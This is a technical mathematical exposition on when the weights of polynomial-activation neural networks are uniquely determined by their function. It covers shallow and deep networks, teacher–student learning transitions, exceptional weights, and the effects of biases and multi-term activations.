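| Inputs n | Activation | Threshold | Largest width with guaranteed uniqueness |
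|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | t^3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | t^4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | t^4 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | t^3 | 22 | 21 |
| 100 | t^3 | 1,717 | 1,716 |
| 768 | t^3 | 98,688.3 | 98,688 |

The first row does not cover x_1^3 + x_2^3, because two neurons are at the threshold. The determinant argument shows its uniqueness instead. The last row covers the transformer-sized layer from the previous section, whose 3,072 neurons needed nine outputs to be unique with squares but need only one with cubes.

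The theorem applies to generic weights. For particular weights we can use Kruskal's condition, which for cubes with non-zero readouts becomes 3k_W ≥ 2h + 2. When n is 768, this condition can hold for at most 1,151 neurons.

### Why only squares mix in pairs

The combined contribution of two neurons is a homogeneous polynomial of degree k in w_1·x and w_2·x, which has k + 1 coefficients. After rescaling, the two neurons have four parameters within the plane of their input weights. Squares have three coefficients, which leaves one free dimension, the rotation, but cubes have four, which leaves none. A pair of squared neurons can therefore mix regardless of the number of inputs, while a generic pair of cubed neurons cannot.

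Three neurons whose input weights lie in one plane have six parameters in that plane. If the power k is 3 or 4, the polynomial they compute has only four or five coefficients, so their weights can change together without changing the polynomial. With three or more inputs, random weights contain no such triple, but training could produce one, so an analyst who wants to rely on the uniqueness theorem should check for it.

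With two inputs, all input weights lie in one plane, and three fourth-power neurons always form such a triple. One function they can compute is

(x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2 = (8/9) [x_1^4 + (x_1/2 + √3x_2/2)^4 + (−x_1/2 + √3x_2/2)^4]

The three neurons point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. To check the formula, write the input as a vector of length r at angle θ. A neuron that points at angle φ computes r^4 cos^4(θ − φ), and

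cos^4 u = 3/8 + (1/2) cos 2u + (1/8) cos 4u

When we add the three neurons, the cos 2u terms are 120 degrees apart and cancel, and so do the cos 4u terms. This leaves 9/8 r^4, and multiplying by the factor 8/9 gives r^4. The calculation works for any three directions spaced 60 degrees apart, so we can rotate all three neurons together by any angle without changing the output.

On the input (1, 0), the original neurons contribute 8/9, 1/18 and 1/18 to the output. Rotating the neurons by 30 degrees changes these contributions to 1/2, 0 and 1/2, but the output is still 1.

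The function (x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2 makes the freedom easy to see because rotating the inputs leaves it unchanged. The freedom comes from the width, since three neurons have six parameters for five coefficients. Other generic functions of three fourth-power neurons with two inputs also have a one-parameter family of alternatives, although a rotation does not usually produce it. Two neurons, which are below the threshold of 2.5, cannot compute (x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2. Their Hessian determinant would be zero along two lines or everywhere, whereas the determinant for this function is 48(x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2, which is zero only at the origin.

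### What a student learns from a squared teacher

All these results assume we know the function on every input, but a learner has only a limited number of examples. The teacher–student studies mentioned earlier examine how much a student can infer from the labels a random teacher gives to these examples.

*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) analyses networks with squared activations and one output. The inputs and the teacher's weights are independent and standard normal, and all readouts are equal. The number of neurons h grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, and the number of examples N in proportion to n^2. The student is given everything about the teacher except its weights. It averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighting each by its probability given the data,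 which achieves the lowest expected error of any method.

Without noise in the labels, the student's error reaches zero when

N/n^2 = h/n − (h/n)^2/2 for h ≤ n, and N/n^2 = 1/2 for h ≥ n

Maillard and colleagues point out that this agrees with the function's number of degrees of freedom. With 100 inputs and 50 neurons, the formula gives 3,750 examples, while the set of functions has 3,775 dimensions. The relative difference shrinks to zero as the network grows. The rotations do not add to the number of examples the student needs, because they do not affect the labels.

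The formula comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but does not prove them. Xu and co-authors later treated this case rigorously, in work that Barbier and colleagues cite.

When the network is narrow (h is a small fraction of n) and the labels are noise-free, the best student predicts no better than one without data until N reaches hn/2, half the number of input weights. Its error is still 75% of the initial value at N = 3hn/4 and reaches zero at N = hn.

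Maillard and colleagues also give an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that reaches the optimal error for large networks. It estimates S without estimating any individual neuron. It corrects its estimate using the labels, then removes noise by adjusting the eigenvalues while leaving the eigenvectors unchanged.

In noise-free experiments with random starts, gradient descent had about twice the optimal error, and averaging the predictions of many runs brought the error close to the optimum. We would expect this if each run ended at a random one of the networks that fit the data. The teacher is also a random member of that set, so the student and the teacher typically deviate from the average prediction by the same amount, and their squared deviations add up. Averaging the predictions of many students removes the student's deviation and leaves only the teacher's.

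### Why more data never reveal squared neurons

With normally distributed weights, the student can learn S perfectly but never the individual neurons, because rotated weights are equally probable. If half the readouts are 1 and half are −1, neurons can still rotate within each half. Weight decay leaves the same rotations free, because it penalizes only the total squared length of the weights, and the probability of normally distributed weights depends only on that length.

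The rotation argument also applies to large networks with unequal readouts. Rotating neurons with readouts 4 and 1 into each other requires a compensating stretch, which changes the length of the weights and so their probability. But a large network has many neurons with nearly equal readouts, and rotating these among themselves barely changes the probability of the weights. Barbier and colleagues therefore sort the readouts into narrow bins and apply the rotation argument within each bin.

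A small hint about the weights would not help, because it cannot single out one of these rotations. The logarithm of their total volume grows like n^2, as fast as the number of examples. The logarithm of the number of reorderings and sign flips grows only like n log n, which is negligible in comparison.

Binary input weights, which are all 1 or −1, rule out almost every rotation. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* predicts that even a squared student can then align with the teacher's neurons once it has enough data. The information needed for this alignment comes from the distribution of the weights rather than from the function.

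### How higher-degree terms make the neurons learnable

For other activations, Barbier and colleagues split σ into Hermite polynomials. The first three after the constant are t, t^2 − 1 and t^3 − 3t, and they are uncorrelated when t is a standard normal number. Each component of the activation gives the labels a component of its own:

| Component of σ | What it depends on | Separate entries for n = 150 |
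|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | the vector a_1w_1 + … + a_hw_h | 150 |
| Degree 2 | the matrix S | 11,325 |
| Degree 3 | the symmetric tensor T | 573,800 |

When N is a multiple of n^2, the student has more than enough data to learn the vector and about enough for the matrix. It has far too little to learn the tensor entry by entry, so the third and higher components at first act as noise in the labels. But with 75 neurons, all the tensor's entries are determined by only 11,250 input weights and 75 readouts, so a student that recovers the neurons can predict the part of the labels that looked like noise.

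Barbier and colleagues therefore predict two phases. With little data, the student learns the vector and part of the matrix, and its weights have almost no overlap with the teacher's. They call this phase universal because the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are normal or binary. The specialisation transition occurs at a critical value of N/n^2, above which the student's neurons begin to align one by one with the teacher's and the error drops. With normal weights, it can occur only if the activation has a component above degree two, which agrees with the uniqueness results for one output.

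*Optimal generalisation and learning transition* puts the transition at N/n^2 ≈ 5.54 for ReLU with normally distributed weights, equal readouts, half as many neurons as inputs and label noise of variance 0.1. With 150 inputs, that is about 125,000 examples, or eleven per input weight. This estimate comes from the first version of the theory, which treated the two phases separately. A later version describes both with one formula.

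Cubes and fourth powers should behave differently before the transition. The Hermite expansion of t^3 is (t^3 − 3t) + 3t, which has no component of degree two. Barbier and colleagues find that without this component the error stays constant until the transition and then falls suddenly, because there is no matrix to learn first. They observed this for the hyperbolic tangent and the polynomial t^3 − 3t. A fourth power has a component of degree two, so a student can learn part of its function through S before it finds any neuron.

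The theory is less certain for activations with a degree-two component, including ReLU. Barbier and colleagues' formula, applied to pure squares with normally distributed weights, predicted alignment for some narrow networks, which the rotation argument rules out. Numerical error may explain the wrong prediction, since the two competing solutions differed by less than about 1% in the quantity that decides between them. Barbier and colleagues still call the formula an approximation for activations with this component, but *Statistical physics of deep learning* conjectures that it is exact for those without it.

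### Neurons with large readouts come first

If the readouts are unequal, the neurons do not all align at once. A neuron with a larger readout affects the labels more, so the student needs fewer examples to find it. Readout size is a fair measure of strength here because all the teacher's input weight vectors have about the same length, though in general rescaling can make any non-zero readout large or small.

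Barbier and colleagues tested teachers whose readouts take four values, ±3/√5 and ±1/√5, with equal frequency. As N grew, the student first aligned with the neurons that had the larger readouts, then with the others in a second transition. In the hyperbolic tangent experiments in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, this second transition came at N/n^2 of about 5 and reduced the error only slightly. If the readouts vary continuously, the theory predicts an unending sequence of transitions, and the overlap with neurons that have very small readouts remains zero even with a lot of data. A trained network could thus predict well even though only some of its neurons match the teacher's.

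### Training may not find the neurons

The optimal student considers all possible weights, which no practical method can do. Barbier and colleagues tested what practical methods achieve, using Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws random weights according to their probability given the data. For binary weights they used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them.

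Samplers started at the teacher's own weights followed the predicted curve for aligned students, but those started at random usually did not. With binary weights and discrete readouts, the sampler never found the aligned solution. With normally distributed weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Adam sometimes found it, but the time they took grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The tests did not settle whether the problem is hard for normally distributed readouts.

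The errors at which these methods get stuck are informative. *Statistical physics of deep learning* compares them with the universal error, the lowest error that the theory predicts for a student without alignment. With equal teacher readouts and large n, the long plateaus were at these levels:

| Method | Activation | Error at the plateau, relative to the universal error |
|---|---|---|
| One sample from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ReLU or hyperbolic tangent | 2 |
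| Adam, same width as the teacher | ReLU | 2 |
| Adam, five times the teacher's width | ReLU | about 1.2 |
| Adam, same width as the teacher | hyperbolic tangent | about 1 |

The value 1.2 matches an average over five independent samples, since averaging s samples multiplies the universal error by (s + 1)/s. A 500-neuron student trained on a 100-neuron teacher thus behaves as if it averaged five independent estimates of the function. Extra width improves the predictions, but in these experiments it did not help Adam find the teacher's neurons.

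An extension of GAMP-RIE to general activations reaches the universal error in polynomial time, but its design prevents it from achieving a lower error. *Statistical physics of deep learning* conjectures that no polynomial-time method does better in the cases where alignment is hard. If the conjecture holds, some teachers have neurons that are determined by the function and could in principle be recovered from the data, but that no polynomial-time method will find.

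### Students with several hidden layers

The October 2025 study *Statistical physics of deep learning* extends the theory to deeper teachers and students. For two hidden layers, it requires activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, which have no degree-two component. For three or more, the activations must also have no degree-one component, which excludes the standard ones. These restrictions keep the number of quantities in the formulas manageable.

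With two hidden layers, the first layer aligns before the second. The student can also learn part of the product W_2W_1 of the two weight matrices without learning either matrix, much as a squared student learns S without W. Even if all the teacher's readouts are equal, the first-layer neurons affect the output with different strengths because each acts through its own column of W_2, and the strongest align first. In the second layer, the weights that connect strong first-layer neurons to second-layer neurons with large readouts align first.

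These unequal strengths may explain a difference in the experiments. At N/n^2 = 4 with equal readouts, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from a random start reached a state where the first layer had aligned but the second had not. With one hidden layer and equal readouts, it had stopped before any alignment. As the networks grew, Adam still got stuck at the universal error and did not reach this partly aligned state.

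In the theory for three or more hidden layers, all layers begin to align at the same amount of data, but the later layers align less closely. Alignment also takes more examples per layer to begin when the teacher is deeper.

Most of these experiments used independent normal inputs. For one hidden layer with the hyperbolic tangent, the study also used images of handwritten digits, reduced to 12 × 12 pixels, with labels from a random teacher. The theory predicted the error well except when there were few examples. This supports the theory for realistic inputs, but the teacher still had the same architecture as the student.

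## Deep networks of power activations

With one hidden layer, two outputs usually fix squared neurons, and one output usually fixes cubed ones. In a deep network, each later layer receives polynomials that the earlier layers have built, and an analyst sees only the final output. With weight matrices W_1, …, W_L and activations of degree k, the network computes

f(x) = W_L σ(W_(L−1) σ( … σ(W_1 x)))

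Consider a network with L layers of weights, no biases, and the activation x^k at each hidden unit. Its outputs are polynomials in the inputs whose terms all have degree k^(L−1). We write d_0 for the number of inputs, d_1 to d_(L−1) for the widths of the hidden layers and d_L for the number of outputs. The exponent k may differ between layers.

Every hidden layer can reorder and rescale its neurons. With a permutation matrix P_ℓ and an invertible diagonal matrix D_ℓ for layer ℓ, the trivial symmetries replace

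W_ℓ by P_ℓ D_ℓ W_ℓ D_(ℓ−1)^(−k) P_(ℓ−1)^T

where the matrices for the inputs and outputs are identities. In a network with two squared hidden layers, for example, we can double all the first-layer weights, keep the second-layer weights and divide the readouts by 16. This combines two rescalings. The second layer divides by 4 to undo the first change and multiplies by 4 to start another, which the readouts undo by dividing by 4^2.

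### The dimension test

The counting test from the first section covers deep networks as well. A network is finitely identifiable exactly when rescaling accounts for all the dimensions of its generic fibers, so the dimension of its function space must be

(d_0d_1 + d_1d_2 + … + d_(L−1)d_L) − (d_1 + … + d_(L−1))

which is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons.

We find the dimension by computing the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the function with respect to the weights. This rank can be lower at special weights than at generic ones, but never higher. Graziani (2026) points out in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* that a single set of weights with full rank therefore proves finite identifiability for the whole architecture. A low rank at random weights is strong evidence that finite identifiability fails, but a proof needs an upper bound on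 the dimension.

Dao and Rodriguez (2026), in *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks*, obtain lower and upper bounds on the dimension for deep networks with squared activations. For the lower bound, they use integer weights and compute the rank modulo a prime, which can lower the rank but not raise it. For the upper bound, they cut the network at a hidden layer of width d. The network's dimension is at most the sum of the dimensions of the two parts, minus d.

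Their main example has widths 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4, 1. Its output is a polynomial of degree 64 in two variables, with 65 coefficients, and the network's functions fill all 65 dimensions. The network has 84 parameters after rescaling, so a generic function has a 19-dimensional family of non-equivalent weights. If the fourth hidden layer has three neurons instead of four, the dimension of the set of functions falls to 39. That layer then receives three polynomials of degree 8 in two variables, with 27 coefficients in total, and the rest of the network computes a polynomial of degree 4 in three variables, with 15 coefficients. Subtracting 3 for the rescaling of the three neurons gives 27 + 15 − 3 = 39.

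The example refuted a conjecture that the smallest networks able to fill their space have widths that first rise and then fall. But the conjecture holds for networks with at most two hidden layers.

### Checking one pair of layers at a time

If two successive weight matrices in a deep network can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function they compute together, then they can also vary without changing the deep network's function. For example, a network with four inputs, 16 cubed neurons and ten outputs has 208 parameters after accounting for rescaling, but ten cubic polynomials in four variables have only 200 coefficients, so some continuous freedom remains. Massarenti and Mella studied the deep network obtained by adding a second cubed activation and a single output. It also has 208 parameters after accounting for rescaling, and they found that the set of functions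 it can compute has dimension 200.

The localization theorem of Usevich and colleagues gives a converse. A deep network is finitely identifiable if, for every hidden layer ℓ, the network with one hidden layer and widths

(min(d_0, …, d_(ℓ−1)), d_ℓ, d_(ℓ+1))

is finitely identifiable. The number of inputs to each pair is therefore capped by the narrowest earlier layer, counting the network's inputs as a layer.

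The cap can prevent the theorem from applying. For example, in a network with widths 3, 4, 6, 6 and squared activations, the first pair, (3, 4, 6), is identifiable. The second pair would be identifiable as (4, 6, 6), but the cap turns it into (3, 6, 6), which has 48 parameters after rescaling and only 36 coefficients. The theorem therefore does not apply, although the deep network has 62 parameters and 90 coefficients, so the parameter count does not rule out identifiability. With a cubic activation in the second hidden layer, the capped pair is identifiable and the theorem applies.

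The proof adds one layer at a time. Let q be the list of polynomials that enter the last activation, so that the network outputs W_L σ(q). Suppose the only small changes to q and W_L that preserve the output are rescalings of the entries of q, with compensating changes to W_L. After we undo these rescalings, any remaining small change to the weights must leave q unchanged. Since the earlier layers are finitely identifiable by assumption, this remaining change can only be a rescaling within those layers.

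We still have to show that generic weights have this property. It is a condition on a rank, so one suitable q is enough, provided that the earlier layers can produce it. Usevich and colleagues call such a q a certificate. We can build one by making the earlier layers output pure powers of the inputs, y_i = x_i^R, where R is the degree reached so far. The entries of q are weighted sums of the y_i, so the last two weight matrices act as a network with one hidden layer and inputs y_i. Terms in q that mix different inputs cannot add freedom, because their exponents keep them separate from the pure powers. The cap arises because a layer of width d can carry at most d pure powers.

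### Narrowing networks, bottlenecks and high degrees

If the widths never increase, the narrowest earlier layer is always the one just before, so the cap has no effect. Each pair has at least as many inputs as neurons, and two outputs are then enough even for squared activations. Usevich and colleagues conclude that such networks are finitely identifiable for every degree of 2 or more if every hidden layer has at least two neurons and there are at least two outputs. With one output, the last hidden layer needs degree 3 or more.

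This settled a conjecture that Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues made in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2025). They had already proved the case where all layers have the same width.

An encoder-decoder network narrows to a bottleneck and widens again. If the bottleneck has b neurons, the network is finitely identifiable when every later hidden layer has at most k(b − 1) neurons, where k is that layer's degree. With a bottleneck of ten neurons, squared decoder layers can therefore have up to 18 neurons each. Usevich and colleagues use stronger uniqueness results for one hidden layer to raise the limit for squares to b(b − 1)/2, which is 45 in this example.

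We can also keep the widths fixed and raise the degree. Kileel, Trager and Bruna conjectured that a high enough degree always gives the expected dimension. Finkel and colleagues proved this for networks without layers of width one, using a theorem that limits when sums of high powers of rational functions can equal 1. Their bound on the degree grows with the square of the largest hidden width. Usevich and colleagues replaced it with a linear bound, showing that the network is finitely identifiable if each hidden layer of width d has degree at least 2d − 1.

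| Largest hidden width | Finkel and colleagues | Usevich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | degree above 37 | degree 3 or more |
| 10 | degree above 2,053 | degree 19 or more |
| 100 | degree above 236,413 | degree 199 or more |

Massarenti and Mella give an independent proof of the linear bound and show that it cannot be improved by much. A network with widths 2, s, 2, 1 and degree k in the first hidden layer has 3s parameters after rescaling. Its second hidden layer receives two polynomials of degree k in two variables, each with k + 1 coefficients, so the function space has at most 2(k + 1) dimensions. For s = 10, any k below 14 is therefore too low, while the general bound requires 19. For s = 3 and a cubed second layer, degree 3 fails and degree 4 works, although the bound requires 5. The smallest factor that works in a linear bound for all architectures, if there is one, therefore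 lies between 3/2 and 2.

### What squares leave free at any depth

If a network has one output and its last hidden layer has squared activations, we can linearly mix the neurons in that layer regardless of the network's depth. The argument for one hidden layer still applies when the squared functions are polynomials in the inputs instead of linear functions. After normalising the readouts to 1 or −1, we can therefore multiply W_(L−1) by any matrix in O(p,q) without changing the output.

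For example, a network with two squared hidden layers may compute

f(x) = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2 + (x_1^2 − x_2^2)^2

Each second-layer neuron combines both first-layer neurons. Rotating the second layer by 45 degrees gives (√2 x_1^2)^2 + (√2 x_2^2)^2, which is the same function, 2x_1^4 + 2x_2^4, but each second-layer neuron now depends on a single input. Whether an analyst finds that the second layer combines the two inputs therefore depends on which of the two equivalent networks they examine.

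The loss of dimensions is the same as with one hidden layer. A network with widths 10, 10, 10, 1 and squared activations has 190 parameters after rescaling, but cutting it at the first hidden layer shows that the dimension is at most 100 + 55 − 10 = 145. The missing 45 dimensions correspond to the rotations of ten neurons.

A hidden layer with a single neuron causes the same problem in the layer before it. The rest of the network depends on that earlier layer only through one weighted sum of its squares, so adding outputs at the end does not help. Massarenti and Mella give widths 3, 2, 1, 2 with squared activations as an example. This is one reason the theorems above require at least two neurons per hidden layer.

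Squared activations also limit how fast a network can widen and remain identifiable. The earlier limit of n(n+1)/2 squared neurons for n inputs applies to every hidden layer, with n replaced by the width d of the previous layer. A layer with more than d(d+1)/2 squared neurons therefore cannot be identified. After a layer of ten neurons, for example, the limit is 55. Having few inputs can lower the limit further. With two inputs, the second squared hidden layer computes homogeneous polynomials of degree 4, which have only five coefficients. Six neurons in that layer are therefore too many, even after a first layer of three, where the width limit alone would allow six.

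As mentioned in the section on one-output squares, a network has infinitely many alternatives if any hidden layer has even one neuron more than the function needs. So if a network has only finitely many alternatives, the activations in each hidden layer must be linearly independent polynomials. Otherwise we could write one neuron's activation as a linear combination of the others and remove that neuron. Usevich and colleagues note that a function may have more than one smallest architecture. For example, some networks with widths 2, 4, 4, 2 might shrink to either 2, 3, 4, 2 or 2, 4, 3, 2.

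### Two deep networks for one function

Usevich and colleagues give a pair of square networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs. Both compute

f(x) = ((x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2, (x_1^2 − x_2^2)^2)

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, before squaring | x_1 and x_2 | x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2 |
| Second layer, before squaring | x_1^2 + x_2^2 and x_1^2 − x_2^2 | x_1^2 + x_2^2 and 2x_1x_2 |
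| First output | first square | first square |
| Second output | second square | first square minus second square |

In network B, the second layer takes half the sum and half the difference of (x_1 + x_2)^2 and (x_1 − x_2)^2. Its second output is correct because

(x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2 − (2x_1x_2)^2 = (x_1^2 − x_2^2)^2

On the input (1, 1), the second layer has the values 2 and 0 before squaring in A, and 2 and 2 in B. Both networks output (4, 0).

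No reordering or rescaling turns A into B, since their first-layer neurons point in different directions. Yet each pair of successive layers in either network, taken alone, is unique up to reordering and rescaling. B matches the final output of A but not the output of its first two layers. An analyst's report that a first-layer neuron responds to x_1 alone would be true of A but not of B.

Graziani proved that the function has exactly three non-equivalent sets of weights over the complex numbers. The third has first-layer neurons x_1 + ix_2 and x_1 − ix_2, so A and B are the only two with real weights.

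The same argument shows when any network of this shape has an alternative. Suppose that all three weight matrices are invertible, and let the second-layer neurons compute

q_1 = a(w_1·x)^2 + b(w_2·x)^2 and q_2 = c(w_1·x)^2 + d(w_2·x)^2

before squaring. The outputs determine which polynomials are combinations of q_1^2 and q_2^2. An alternative second layer requires another perfect square among them. Any such combination factors into two combinations of q_1 and q_2, possibly with complex coefficients. These factors are not proportional, so their product is a perfect square only if each is itself a square, and therefore a multiple of (w_1·x)^2 or (w_2·x)^2. Solving for the coefficients shows that this happens exactly when

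ad + bc = 0

In network A, this sum is 1·(−1) + 1·1 = 0. Random weights almost never satisfy the equation, so a generic network of this shape is unique up to the trivial symmetries.

Near-coincidences still matter in practice. If we change the entry −1 in A's second layer to −0.99, the new function determines the weights again. But network B, which has quite different neurons, reproduces the new function with an error of less than 0.02 on all inputs of length one.

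Squares are special here because of the identity that generates Pythagorean triples, (x_1^2 − x_2^2)^2 + (2x_1x_2)^2 = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2. A polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem rules out similar identities for cubes and higher powers, and Graziani uses it to show that this kind of alternative does not exist if the second hidden layer has degree 3 or more.

### From finitely many alternatives to one

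The localization theorem guarantees only finite identifiability. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that its conditions also imply global identifiability, meaning that a generic function has only one set of weights up to the trivial symmetries. Networks A and B do not contradict the conjecture, because the set of weights with ad + bc = 0 has measure zero.

Massarenti and Mella proved global identifiability for networks with at least two outputs, at least two neurons in every hidden layer and degrees of at least 2d − 1. One generic output leaves finitely many candidates for the space spanned by the activations of the last hidden layer, and a second output singles out one of them. That space then determines the neurons, layer by layer, because the k-th powers of any 2d linear functions are linearly independent when k is at least 2d − 1 and no two of the functions are proportional.

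These theorems concern generic weights, and a trained network's weights may not be generic. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a result that applies to particular weights. Let D be the largest width among the hidden and output layers. If the degree exceeds 4D(D − 1) and no neuron is inactive or redundant, the function determines the weights up to the trivial symmetries. A neuron with zero input weights also counts as inactive, and a neuron is redundant if its input weights are proportional to another neuron's. We can check both conditions directly in a trained network, but with layers of ten neurons the degree would have to exceed 360. The conditions are not enough for squared activations, since networks A and B have no inactive or redundant neurons.

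Networks with shared weights are another exception to generic results. In a convolutional layer, many entries of the weight matrix must be equal. Such matrices have measure zero among all weight matrices, so these networks need a separate proof. *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hendi, Persson and Larfors, 2026) gives one for layers whose neurons correspond to the elements of a finite group. It proves global identifiability at any depth for all degrees of at least 2, up to rescaling and the action of the group.

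### Exceptional weights

An inactive or redundant neuron enlarges the fiber. According to Kohn and colleagues, it adds at least m − 1 dimensions, where m is the width of the narrower neighbouring layer, so at least nine if both neighbours have ten neurons. The matrix of derivatives must then have a lower rank than at generic weights. They prove that for degrees above 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), the rank drops only at weights with such neurons. This bound is 72,900 for two hidden layers and D = 10.

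Kohn and colleagues connect this to the tendency of trained networks to behave like smaller ones. Singular learning theory, which studies weights where the derivatives degenerate, predicts that learning favours weights of low rank under certain assumptions. If only weights with removable neurons have low rank, then learning favours networks that we can prune. The theorem identifies these weights but does not analyse whether training reaches them, and it requires activation degrees far higher than those used in practice.

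Graziani found another kind of exceptional function, one without a drop in rank. At both A and B, the matrix of derivatives has rank 8, the full value for their architecture, so examining either network and its derivatives alone would show nothing unusual. Small changes to the weights of A or B each produce an 8-dimensional set of functions, and these two sets cross at f with different tangent directions. When the complex alternative is included, the tangent directions together span 10 dimensions. The function is therefore a singular point of the function space, even though all its neurons are active and none is redundant.

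Such crossings also occur with more than two neurons per layer. Graziani built similar examples for networks with two successive squared layers of width w, and checked 19 architectures with w from 2 to 7 in exact arithmetic. All of them had such singular points, where the number of tangent directions exceeded the dimension of the function space by 5w − 8. Crossings also occur with one hidden layer, for instance with three inputs, 14 neurons of degree 8 and one output. Graziani conjectures that, for a given list of widths, the crossings disappear once all the degrees are high enough, at least after merging any layers that can be merged without changing the functions. It remains open whether these crossings affect training the way low-rank weights may.

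## Polynomials with several terms, biases and skip connections

The networks so far used activations with a single power and no biases. Suppose we add a linear term to the square, so that σ(t) = t^2 + t. With one output and every readout fixed at 1, the network computes

f(x) = |Wx|^2 + u·(Wx)

where u = (1, …, 1) is the all-ones vector. Let W have full row rank, and replace it by MW. Terms of degree one cannot compensate for terms of degree two, so M has to preserve each part separately. The quadratic part puts M in O(h), as for pure squares. The linear part requires u^T MW = u^T W, and because the rows of W are independent, this means M^T u = u. Since M^T is the inverse of M, M fixes u as well. It can only rotate or reflect the h − 1 dimensions perpendicular to u, so the extra term reduces O(h) to O(h−1).

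For two neurons, O(1) contains only the identity and the exchange of the two neurons. Three neurons can still turn continuously around the axis (1, 1, 1). A turn by 60 degrees, for example, replaces the neurons x_1, x_2 and x_3 by

(2x_1 − x_2 + 2x_3)/3, (2x_1 + 2x_2 − x_3)/3 and (−x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3)/3

Both the sum of the three neurons and the sum of their squares stay the same.

If training can also change the readouts, more weight settings give the same function. The function x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_1 + x_2 comes from the input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) with readouts 1. It also comes from (4/7, 3/7) with readout 1.96 and (−3, 4) with readout 0.04. The neurons rotate as before, but their lengths and readouts must now change with the rotation. The sum of the readouts stays at 2 because every neuron's input is −1/2 at the stationary points of f, so f equals −1/4 times the sum there.

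| Activation, one output, independent input weights | Free dimensions with readouts fixed at 1 | Free dimensions with trained readouts |
|---|---|---|
| t^2 | h(h−1)/2 | h(h+1)/2 |
| t^2 + t | (h−1)(h−2)/2 | h(h−1)/2 |

With ten neurons, the linear term reduces 45 dimensions to 36 in the first case and 55 to 45 in the second.

Free rescaling disappears when the activation has terms of different degrees. With squared and linear terms, the condition σ(ct) = bσ(t) requires b = c^2 and b = c, so the only nonzero solution is c = 1. In general, terms of different degrees i and j require c^i = c^j, so a nonzero c can only be 1 or −1. The value −1 works when the degrees are all even, as in t^4 + t^2, or all odd.

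With one hidden layer, the degree-i terms in the output come only from the activation's degree-i term, so equivalent weights must be equivalent for each power separately. For t^3 + t^2, the cubic part usually fixes the neurons of a one-output network up to order and scale. Scaling a neuron's input weights by c requires dividing its readout weight by c^3 to preserve the cubic part. This multiplies the neuron's quadratic part by c^2/c^3 = 1/c, so c must be 1 and the only remaining symmetry is reordering the neurons.

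This argument needs all the neurons to share one known polynomial. *Identifiability of an X-rank decomposition of polynomial maps* (Comon, Qi and Usevich, 2016) studies sums in which each neuron has its own polynomial, a model that engineers use to identify nonlinear systems. In this model, the function does not determine the scale of a neuron's input weights, because we can multiply them by any nonzero c and compensate by dividing the neuron's coefficient of t^i by c^i for each i.

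### Biases as a constant input

A bias b_i changes what neuron i receives from w_i·x to w_i·x + b_i. With pure squares and readouts of 1, the output is |Wx + b|^2, and rotating the whole vector Wx + b leaves its length unchanged. The new weights are MW and the new biases Mb, so the biases behave like one more column of W. Godfrey and colleagues prove the same rule for all intertwiner groups. If we rotate the two neurons of (x_1 + 1)^2 + x_2^2 by 53 degrees, we get

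(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.6)^2 + (−0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 − 0.8)^2

The rotation changes the second neuron's bias from 0 to −0.8, so an analyst can't treat an individual bias in such a network as the neuron's own threshold.

Biases also explain why t^2 + t has a smaller symmetry group than t^2. Since t^2 + t = (t + 1/2)^2 − 1/4, a network with this activation and no biases is a squared network whose biases all equal 1/2, apart from a constant in the output. Only rotations M that fix the all-ones vector u keep the biases at 1/2. If we allow trained biases b, the symmetry group is again all of O(h), with M acting on b + u/2.

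*Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) uses this kind of shift for polynomials of any degree k. If a_k and a_(k−1) are the coefficients of t^k and t^(k−1), replacing t by t − a_(k−1)/(k a_k) removes the term of degree k − 1. For example, it turns t^3 + 3t^2 into t^3 − 3t + 2. Trained biases can absorb the shift, so when a network has them, the term of degree k − 1 places no extra restriction on the weights.

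Usevich and colleagues handle biases by homogenization, which replaces the constant 1 with an extra input x_0. They multiply each term of the polynomial by the power of x_0 that brings it up to the polynomial's degree, so 3x_1^2 + 2x_1 + 5 becomes 3x_1^2 + 2x_1x_0 + 5x_0^2. Setting x_0 = 1 restores the original. In the network, every hidden layer gets one extra neuron that passes the constant on. The extended first weight matrix has the rows (w_i, b_i), followed by the row (0, …, 0, 1), and the output bias becomes the weight vector from the extra neuron to the outputs. A biased network with widths n, h, m becomes an unbiased one with widths n + 1, h + 1, m.

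The extended network can have more symmetries than the original because its extra neuron is an ordinary one and can mix with the others. With squared activations, a single output, and all readouts and the output bias set to 1, the h + 1 neurons can mix by O(h+1). Only the subgroup O(h) leaves the neuron x_0 fixed.

Because their last row is fixed, the extended matrices have measure zero among all matrices of their size, so theorems about generic weights do not directly apply to them. For one hidden layer, Usevich and colleagues prove that identifiability still carries over. This is plausible because an invertible change of the inputs can turn any non-zero last row into (0, …, 0, 1) without affecting uniqueness. For deep networks with power activations, they adapt their localization theorem, and the degree that suffices for a hidden layer of width d rises from 2d − 1 to 2d + 1.

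### Shifted copies that cancel

Biases make new coincidences possible. Three copies of one squared neuron with different biases can add up to a constant:

(t + 1)^2 − 2t^2 + (t − 1)^2 = 2

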